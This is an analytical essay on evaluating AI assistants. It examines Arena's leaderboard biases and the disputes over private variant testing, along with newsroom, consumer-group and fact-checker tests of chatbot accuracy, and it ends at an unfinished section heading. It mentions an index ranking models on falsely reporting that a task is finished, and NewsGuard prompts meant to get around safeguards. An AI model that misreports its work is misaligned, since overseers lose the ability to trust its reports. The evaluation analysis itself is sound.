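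The team divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens the result is 20/60, or 0.33, while for answers of 520 and 500 it is 0.02. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

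Style correction can take away credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The correction also doesn't check facts, so a model that gives wrong answers in short, plain sentences gets no penalty unless voters notice the errors.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through in 2026 and found two more biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both. It also publishes rankings for the hardest 5.5% of questions and for fields such as medicine and law. Harder questions separate the models more clearly, but voters are less likely to know the right answers.

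### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), released that spring, is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combined data on 2 million battles, as Arena calls its paired comparisons, and audited 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the others at universities and a nonprofit institute. The paper discloses that the work began when Cohere noticed that Arena was showing voters one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check the paper's claims against Arena's point-by-point reply.

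The first charge was selective disclosure. Companies could enter several unreleased models under invented names, learn the scores, and publish only the one they liked. Singh and colleagues collected random battles from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The team found none from academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had an unstated policy known only to a few favoured providers.

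Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. The charge of favouritism is weaker than the paper suggests, because nobody has shown that Arena turned a smaller developer away. However, Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy was unclear. Arena confirmed that it published results only for publicly available models, so the low scores of abandoned variants did stay private.

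The second charge was that a few companies received most of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data through its models' battles and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

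Arena objected that the paper put open models at about 9% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is over definitions. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena did not dispute that the largest companies get the most data. It said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often make several of the best models. That is a sensible way to run a free chat site, but it also lets those companies learn more about what voters ask and like.

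### Learning what the voters ask

This information is useful because some questions recur from month to month. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The questions also reflect the interests of a user base that leans towards software developers. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

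To see what a company could gain from the data, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except for the share of Arena conversations in the training material. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order, so training on Arena data had improved the model's answers to Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

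Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a model, not by human voters, so its results show nothing about scores on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data. If it did hold, the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, which is hard to believe. The experiment shows that training on the data improves a model's score on Arena's questions when another model is the judge, but it can't reliably tell us how many points a company gains with human voters.

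The paper's last charge was that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. The questions change over time, and a retired model cannot earn votes on the newer ones. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one halfway through, just as the mix of tasks was changing, and the order of all four changed. Reweighting the old votes cannot fully solve this, because they don't show how the retired model would handle the new tasks. Arena did not contest the point. It promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

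### The best of many tries

When a company tests many variants and publishes the best, its gain depends partly on luck. Even identical copies of one model get different scores, because different people vote on different questions. If a company submits ten identical copies and keeps the highest score, that score is higher than the others only by luck.

The size of this effect depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. A margin of error of 6 points with 12,000 votes corresponds to about 17 points with 1,500 votes, or a standard error of roughly 9 points. If the scores of identical variants follow a bell curve, the highest will exceed the true score by the following amounts on average.

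| Identical variants tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, with a standard error of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 18 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20 |

A 14-point lead means winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, a difference no user would notice. It can still move a model several places at the top of a leaderboard. On Arena's price page, only 13 points separated Claude Fable 5 (1506) from Gemini 3.8 Flash (1493), with two other models in between.

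The extra points fade as new votes come in, because the new votes weren't selected for being lucky. If Arena averages old and new votes together, a variant that gained 14 points on its first 1,500 votes keeps 7 after 1,500 more votes and 1.4 after 13,500 more. Arena made this argument in its reply and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives about 14 for that case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable.

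Singh and colleagues had claimed a much larger gain. Their summary gives roughly 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena correctly objected that these numbers came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what chance produces at Arena's usual numbers of votes.

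The team also tested the live site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that may publish the 1069 and discard the 1052 benefits from the noise.

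When the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead will persist however many new votes come in. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. Arena regards helping companies find their best version as one of its services. The benefit is less clear for a buyer who cares about accuracy, because voters may prefer the winning version for its length or tone.

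### Llama 4

Choosing a better variant also makes sense only if the company releases it. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its entry on Arena was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Arena said the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as Arena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the version that people could download.

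More votes would have made this score more precise but would not have corrected it, because voters were rating an experimental model while customers used a different one. The model on the leaderboard has to be the one on sale, and confirming that requires either the company's assurance or a test of the public version.

### Rigged votes

Blind voting works only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Researchers studying vote rigging have found that voters often can, either by getting a model to name its maker or by using software to recognise its style. In simulations on past data, hundreds or thousands of votes cast with this knowledge were enough to move a chosen model up the ranking. Other researchers found that deleting a handful of votes from real records could change which model came first.

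A small number of votes can change the order of closely ranked models. When a model has about 13,000 votes and wins around half of them, one extra win raises its score by roughly a fortieth of a point. The second Opus version in spring 2026 was one point behind the first, so about 40 extra wins would have tied them. Moving it 12 points, enough to separate two such models statistically, would have taken about 450. A determined group of fans or a company launching a product could cast that many votes, though neither would know in advance which models the site would show them.

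Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. It also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity. In January 2026 it started applying this second filter more consistently, which changed the rankings very little. The small change is mildly reassuring, although a careful attacker would try to avoid the first filter by voting like everyone else.

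Willison reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by suggesting OpenRouter as another source of rankings. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between different companies' models and publishes figures on which ones they use. Developers have real work to do, so their choices are harder to fake than free votes. But those choices also depend on price and speed, so heavy use of a model doesn't prove that it is accurate.

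### Arena's present rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. Companies may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Each variant stays on the site until the company withdraws it or it has enough votes for a stable score, which takes at least 1,000. Arena gives the company the score privately, along with conversation data to help it improve the model. Unreleased models can appear in up to 80% of battles.

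If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in, without specifying how many. In 2025, Arena said it would use such a label only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and it set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. Arena can also drop old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

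Only companies that want a public score before a model's general launch must confirm to Arena in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. The launch must follow within two weeks, and Arena removes the score if the released model is different. This rule would cover a case like Llama 4 if the company sought an early score. For models already on the market, Arena tests a publicly available version, and nobody can stop the test or suppress the result once it has started.

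Even with the right model, the scores may not apply to the consumer websites, because Arena generally reaches models through their APIs and may use different settings. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* records that the November 2026 entries for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both labelled "Max", for maximum reasoning effort. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let a provider choose the system prompt for the test. The current version omits the sentence allowing this.

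### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena was an academic project before it became a business. When it first took outside investment, Arena, then called LMArena, promised to always be neutral and open. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of models' performance based on its users' votes and conversations. By June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin, who notes that the income depends on how much customers use the service, not on recurring subscriptions.

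*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the October funding round valued Arena at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Arena said in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it had begun to take on this role. Alongside the announcement, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as falsely reporting that a task is finished.

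The AI developers that Arena ranks are thus also among its customers, a conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies and company auditors share. Arena's pricing adds to the conflict. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. If companies pay for their private tests through this service, such a limit would reduce Arena's revenue.

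Arena has a good defence against the suspicion that it sells places on the leaderboard. The public casts the votes, and Arena has released the software that turns them into scores, along with some of the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its customers compete with one another, so if it favoured one, it would risk losing the others. Its data would also be worth little if people stopped trusting the ranking. Nobody has produced evidence that a payment changed a score.

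This defence is weaker for the rules that decide which votes exist. Arena chooses how often each model appears, when to retire it, how many private variants a company may test and which results stay secret. A lenient rule on private testing benefits all the large developers, so even as rivals they have little reason to object. Outsiders can't detect the effect by rerunning the software either, because the public data omits the scores of abandoned variants. Arena could remove much of the doubt by publishing the number of variants each company tested privately beside its score. Singh and colleagues asked it to publish every variant's result, but the current policy requires neither disclosure.

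## Tests of the live products by newsrooms, fact-checkers and consumer groups

Benchmarks mostly test models through the API, and Arena's voters often can't tell whether an answer is true. Several newsrooms, fact-checkers and consumer groups have instead put questions to the live assistants and had someone who knows the subject mark the answers. Marking by hand is slow, so most of these tests use only a few dozen questions, and each tester chose questions close to its own work.

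### News questions marked by journalists

For their 2025 study, the EBU and BBC recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The organisers took 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had published something about. Each broadcaster put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in a new chat each time. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers, plus 353 answers to questions on local matters. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had credited the broadcaster with opinions it never expressed. Project staff then rechecked every fault that a journalist had called significant, which could remove false alarms but not find errors the journalists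 had missed.

Significant faults were most common in sourcing, at 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. The rate of faults also varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information was one of the most common problems. In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

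The assistants had different weaknesses. Copilot left out important context in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the others, but it rarely misquoted anyone. Gemini had significant errors in 20% of the answers in which it quoted someone directly. When the EBU and BBC counted misquotation as inaccuracy, all four assistants had inaccuracy rates between 18% and 22%, so Gemini's lead on plain factual accuracy mostly disappears.

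The test differed somewhat from ordinary use. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites. They lifted the blocks for the test and restored them afterwards, so the assistants had better material than usual. The questions also had to be settled well in advance, which excluded most breaking stories, the kind assistants handle worst. Both choices probably made the assistants look better than they are. But every prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would type and which probably made Gemini perform worse.

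The BBC had run a smaller round in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over time. The share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, too large a drop to be chance. Inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so these figures may understate the improvement. However, the second round also had fewer fast-moving stories, which would exaggerate it.

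### Consumer advice marked by experts

Which? ran its test in September 2025, with 40 questions on money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a clean browser each time, on a virtual computer they could reset between runs. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked 228 answers. Perplexity scored 71 out of 100, Google's AI Overviews 70, Gemini 69, Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

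AI Overviews are the summaries above Google's search results, and Google produced one for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? adjusted the score in proportion, which is fair only if the other 12 questions were no harder than the rest. *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's magazine-style account of the same test, compares the Overviews with Gemini on the questions that both answered. The Overviews did better on law and health, and Gemini did better on money and travel. Knowing that the same company makes two products therefore doesn't help much in predicting how they will do on a given question.

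The differences at the top of the table are too small to act on. If an assistant's scores varied by about 20 points from one question to the next, its average over 40 questions would have a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the gap between first and fourth place. Meta AI was 13 points behind fourth place, which is probably not due to chance.

Which? included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each of the four subject areas. One was about investing £25,000 in an ISA, which is over the limit. Meta AI, last in the table, caught the mistake, as did Gemini and Perplexity, but ChatGPT and Copilot missed it. Other errors could also have cost people money. ChatGPT stated that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, which it isn't for British residents travelling without a visa. AI Overviews and Meta AI wrongly suggested that anyone with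 slow broadband could leave their contract without a penalty. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies known for high fees alongside the free government service.

Some of the marks reflect a judgement about advice rather than a matter of fact like the ISA limit. Which? marked Gemini down for suggesting that a customer withhold money from a builder who does a bad job, because this can lead to deadlock or put the customer in breach of contract. Another adviser might have been more lenient.

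None of the companies that replied disputed a particular error. Google said that Gemini reminds users to double-check and recommends professionals on sensitive subjects. Microsoft said that Copilot links to its sources and that it encourages people to verify what they read. OpenAI recommended using ChatGPT's search tool to research products and said that GPT-5 was its most accurate default model yet. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity sent only an automated acknowledgement. OpenAI's advice is sensible, but Which? notes that search options are often off by default, so customers have to know to turn them on.

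### False claims already in circulation

NewsGuard runs a narrower test of whether an assistant will repeat specific falsehoods that are spreading online. For each round, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten false claims from the company's catalogue and write three prompts about each, which makes 30 prompts per assistant. One prompt asks neutrally about the claim. Another assumes the claim is true and asks for more detail. The third is written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation, and may include instructions meant to get around the assistant's safeguards. An analyst marks each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as misinformation.

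Critics have objected that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some people ask loaded questions and propagandists use chatbots to write their material. That is a good reason to run such a test, but combining neutral, leading and malicious prompts in one rate makes the result hard to use. If an assistant writes a fake news article on request, the person asking knows it is false, and the harm falls on later readers. A person deciding whether to believe an assistant's answers needs the results for the neutral and leading prompts.

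In September 2025, NewsGuard published each assistant's results by name for the first time, covering its August round. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* lists the rates for eight of the ten assistants. The table shows these rates as answers out of 30, with 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the 30 prompts were independent.

| Assistant | False answers out of 30 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
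| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 3 | 10% | 4% to 26% |
| Gemini | 5 | 17% | 7% to 34% |
| Copilot | 11 | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 11 | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Meta AI | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 47% | 30% to 64% |
| Pi (Inflection) | 17 | 57% | 39% to 73% |

Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers, and each one's score is well inside the other's interval, so this test does not show which is better. Pi's interval is entirely above both of theirs, so Pi is very probably worse on prompts of this kind. Claude and ChatGPT probably differ too, even though their intervals overlap slightly, because a gap of 30 points would seldom arise by chance between two equally good assistants.

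How many prompts would it take to separate Claude from Gemini? If their true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed for each assistant is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With the constant 7.84, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. For rates of 10% and 16.7%, the formula gives about 400 prompts per assistant, more than 13 times as many as NewsGuard used.

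The number of prompts needed is probably higher, because the test uses three prompts about each claim. An assistant that finds a good fact-check of a claim will tend to handle all three well, and one that finds only the false story may fail all three. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs twice as many prompts, or about 800, covering about 270 claims. At a correlation of 1, NewsGuard's 30 prompts would provide no more information than ten independent prompts. Giving every assistant the same claims makes up for some of this, since no assistant gets an easier set.

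Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% in a year while Claude's stayed the same. Each round used 30 prompts, so Gemini went from two false answers to five.

The average for all the assistants rests on about 300 answers, but these concern only ten claims, and some months bring harder claims than others. In its *AI False Claims Monitor* for June 2025, NewsGuard reported false claims in 28% of answers and attributed this to the amount of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. The rate was 20% the next month, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. Assistants are unlikely to have become so much better and then so much worse within ten weeks. NewsGuard's headline that the rate had nearly doubled in a year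 compared August 2025 with August 2024, when it was 18%. Comparing July 2025 with July 2024 might not have shown such a rise.

By 2026 the monitor had become quarterly. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for 11 assistants, below August's figure and about the same as June's. Even a quarterly test can soon be out of date. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists ChatGPT-5.2 among the products tested, although OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant as the new default that month.

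### Propaganda, chatbots and ordinary search

In August 2026, the US public radio network NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a test it ran with NewsGuard. The test covered 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. Researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and left out malicious prompts. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

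NPR's reviewers checked whether each answer began with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. They counted an answer that met all three criteria as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the faulty premise.

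NPR wrote in its headline that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well". In July 2025 NewsGuard had also recorded debunks in 75% of answers, and presented the rest as a 25% fail rate. The tests used different prompts and claims, so the match may be a coincidence, but readers would be unlikely to guess from the two headlines that the results were so close.

NPR, unlike the other testers, also checked what people would have found without a chatbot. It ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. This standard is generous to the search engines, because a user may click on a bad link. The chatbots still completely failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the plain links. Google's summaries debunked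 most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. However, Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The questions may well be rare, so a quarter can't be taken as the error rate for everyday use. The point about context is weaker. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it warn that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat was better than none but doubted that it excused repeating disinformation first.

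After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary, and Google said that it had updated some of its responses. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore give better results, even if the products had not improved on other questions. NewsGuard partly avoids this problem by using claims that are spreading at the time, but this makes its results vary from month to month.

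### The same questions every day

Full Fact published the first results of its benchmark in October 2026. Its fact-checkers and data scientists wrote 22 questions, from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and put them to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and avoiding misinformation.

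Repeating the 22 questions daily could produce up to 1,540 answers from each chatbot, far more than the other tests did. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot's answers stay the same from day to day. It adds little to what the benchmark can show about other subjects, because all 70 answers to a question cover the same subject.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. They sometimes gave old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

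Full Fact had been more critical two months earlier, finding that multiple models repeated false claims about recent fakes and rumours both before and after it published its corrections. A working paper by Wack, cited by NPR, may explain part of the difference. It found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as they usually are in the first days of a rumour. Voter ID, by contrast, has had years of careful coverage. But the errors that persisted after Full Fact's corrections show that one reliable article does not always stop models from repeating a false claim.

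These testers agree more about what goes wrong than about which assistant is worst. A year earlier, with different questions and experts, Which? had also found that the assistants often overlooked differences between the rules in different parts of the UK. The broadcasters had also found that assistants presented old information as current. Agreement between separate testers is stronger evidence than any one tester's ranking, and users can check for these errors whichever assistant they choose.

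### Why Gemini came last, third and second

Four assistants appear in all three of the named comparisons from 2025.

| Assistant | EBU and BBC: any significant fault | EBU and BBC: significant inaccuracy | Which?: score out of 100 | NewsGuard: false claims repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 69 | 17% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 71 | 47% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 68 | 37% |
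| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 64 | 40% |

Gemini came last in the EBU and BBC's test because they counted faulty sourcing as an error. They found significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, typically by crediting the broadcaster named in the prompt but linking to something else or to nothing. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited "CBC News", but none of its five links led there.

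The EBU and BBC suspect that the opening request to use a broadcaster's sources caused much of this. Gemini may have credited the broadcaster without finding its articles. If so, someone who asks about the fires without that request would see fewer false credits than the test suggests. The request is less likely to explain why Gemini left out links altogether, so Gemini probably had a real sourcing problem that the test made look worse. Results also varied by broadcaster. In the BBC's set, 47% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing faults.

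Which? criticised weak sources in its commentary but did not score them separately, and NewsGuard scores only whether an answer repeats the false claim. With sourcing set aside, the broadcasters' ranking no longer contradicts the Which? ranking. The broadcasters' inaccuracy results and the Which? scores both have Gemini and Perplexity in the first two places, then Copilot, then ChatGPT. The margins are small and the broadcasters tested an older version of ChatGPT, so this agreement could be luck.

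Perplexity's results were unusually uneven. It had the fewest faults in the broadcasters' test, came first in Which?'s and was second from bottom in NewsGuard's. The most likely reason is that the tests asked different kinds of questions. For a common question about tax or flight delays, a search finds plenty of sound pages, so an assistant that follows its sources closely does well. NewsGuard picks claims for which a search may find mostly false pages, and an assistant that follows those closely gets the answer wrong. NewsGuard blames live web search for the rise in false answers. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving Perplexity both kinds of question under the same conditions.

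### Names and interests

For the first year of its audits, NewsGuard published only averages. It explains in its FAQ that every major chatbot had proved vulnerable, and that naming a "worst offender" would draw attention away from an industry-wide problem. When NewsGuard changed this policy in September 2025, its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, gave another reason for it: "We've kept our AI audit results anonymous to encourage collaboration with the platforms." He added that the stakes had grown too high. The company also said that a year of audits had given it enough data to draw conclusions about each chatbot.

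Naming the assistants was right for consumers, because an average doesn't help anyone choose between them. The argument about data is only half convincing. Twelve monthly rounds would give about 360 prompts per assistant, close to the 400 needed to separate the top two, but the ranking that made the news used a single round of 30 prompts. Pooled results for the year would have been a much better basis for the ranking, even though the companies updated their models during that time.

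NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in collaboration. It says its data helps "fine-tune and provide guardrails for generative AI models", so the companies it grades are also potential customers. That gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them, but also a reason to show that their products have a problem its data could help solve. NPR's involvement is a partial check, because NPR's staff reviewed the answers themselves. But they relied on NewsGuard for the list of false stories and the fact-checks, so the two tests are not fully independent.

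The broadcasters have more at stake, because assistants answer questions that might otherwise have brought readers to their sites. The study includes complaints about unauthorised use of their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada, whose journalists marked some of the answers, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The lawsuit may also have affected the answers themselves. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the sources ChatGPT cited to it came from Wikipedia, and the study suggests that the dispute may explain why.

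The study's recommendations match these interests. They include more control over how assistants use publishers' content, prominent links, and attention from regulators to how easily people can find public broadcasters' work. When it published the results, the EBU (2025) pressed regulators to enforce existing laws. DW, the German broadcaster that took part in the study, reported on a joint campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out" for AI companies to take more responsibility for how they handle news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), about an event in Geneva that July, cites the 45% figure alongside the EBU's demands, though the answers behind that figure were by then more than a year old.

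These interests probably affected what the broadcasters measured more than how they marked it. Broadcasters care more than most readers about whether an assistant credits the right newsroom or attributes opinions to it that it didn't express. But the journalists had little room for bias on a question such as whether Francis was still pope. The EBU and BBC also published results that weakened their own case, including the improvement since the first round and the full counts showing Gemini's lead on factual accuracy.

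Which? has a milder conflict of interest. The helpline experts who marked the answers give the same kind of advice to its members, and a free assistant that did it well would compete with them. Full Fact says its benchmark exists because AI companies should not assess their own products, and it promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that the benchmark will be public and open to audit. The first report includes the questions and model answers, so outsiders can challenge the marking, but companies can also correct those 22 answers without changing the rest of the product.

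### What people do with the answers

How much these errors matter depends on how many people ask assistants such questions and whether they check the answers. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's international survey used AI chatbots for news, up three points in a year. Among those under 35, the figure was 16%. In Britain the share is about one in five, according to the Ofcom survey described in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). The Which? survey of 4,189 British adults found that 19% always or often relied on AI for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice.

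Surveys of trust are harder to interpret. Separate BBC research, cited in the broadcasters' study, found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. In the Which? survey, 47% of those who searched with AI had at least "reasonable" trust in the results. Complete trust is unlikely to be nearly as common among all adults as moderate trust is among users, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of these figures. Stanford HAI reports that about half of the American adults who get news from AI have come across information they believed was inaccurate, and that about a third found it hard to separate true claims from false ones.

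Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). For the rest, the broadcasters' accuracy figures matter more than the 76%. Links can also give users unwarranted confidence. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

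All these tests used scripted questions, and the markers read every answer to the end. Ordinary users may stop after the first paragraph and miss a caveat in the sixth. They may also get better answers than the testers did by following up. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better second answer. A test that starts a new chat for every question, as the broadcasters' did, cannot measure this improvement.

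AISI measured the effect on users directly in a trial where participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search, and had their beliefs measured before and after. Belief in true information rose and belief in false information fell, by the same amount in both groups. This held on all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The participants came from one country during a single election and used a handful of models in short sessions, so the result may not extend to other subjects or to months of daily use. The trial does show that an assistant can make mistakes and still leave people better informed than before, and no worse informed than if they had used a search engine.

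An assistant can also do worse with real users than in a test. Someone who writes a test question about an illness knows the diagnosis and includes the symptoms that point to it. A patient doesn't know which symptoms matter, so they may leave out the important one. They may also misread a correct answer or ignore it. To find out how often assistants fail users in these ways, testers would have to give people a problem to solve, let them question the assistant in their own words, and grade what they decide to do.

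## Why tests of the same assistants disagreed: voting questions in the 2026 US midterms

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, four organisations tested how well AI assistants answer questions about elections. They reported headline failure rates of 90%, 29%, 13.9% and zero. All four tested ChatGPT, and voting rules have official answers that any tester can look up, so the election is a good case for studying why such tests disagree.

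### The four studies

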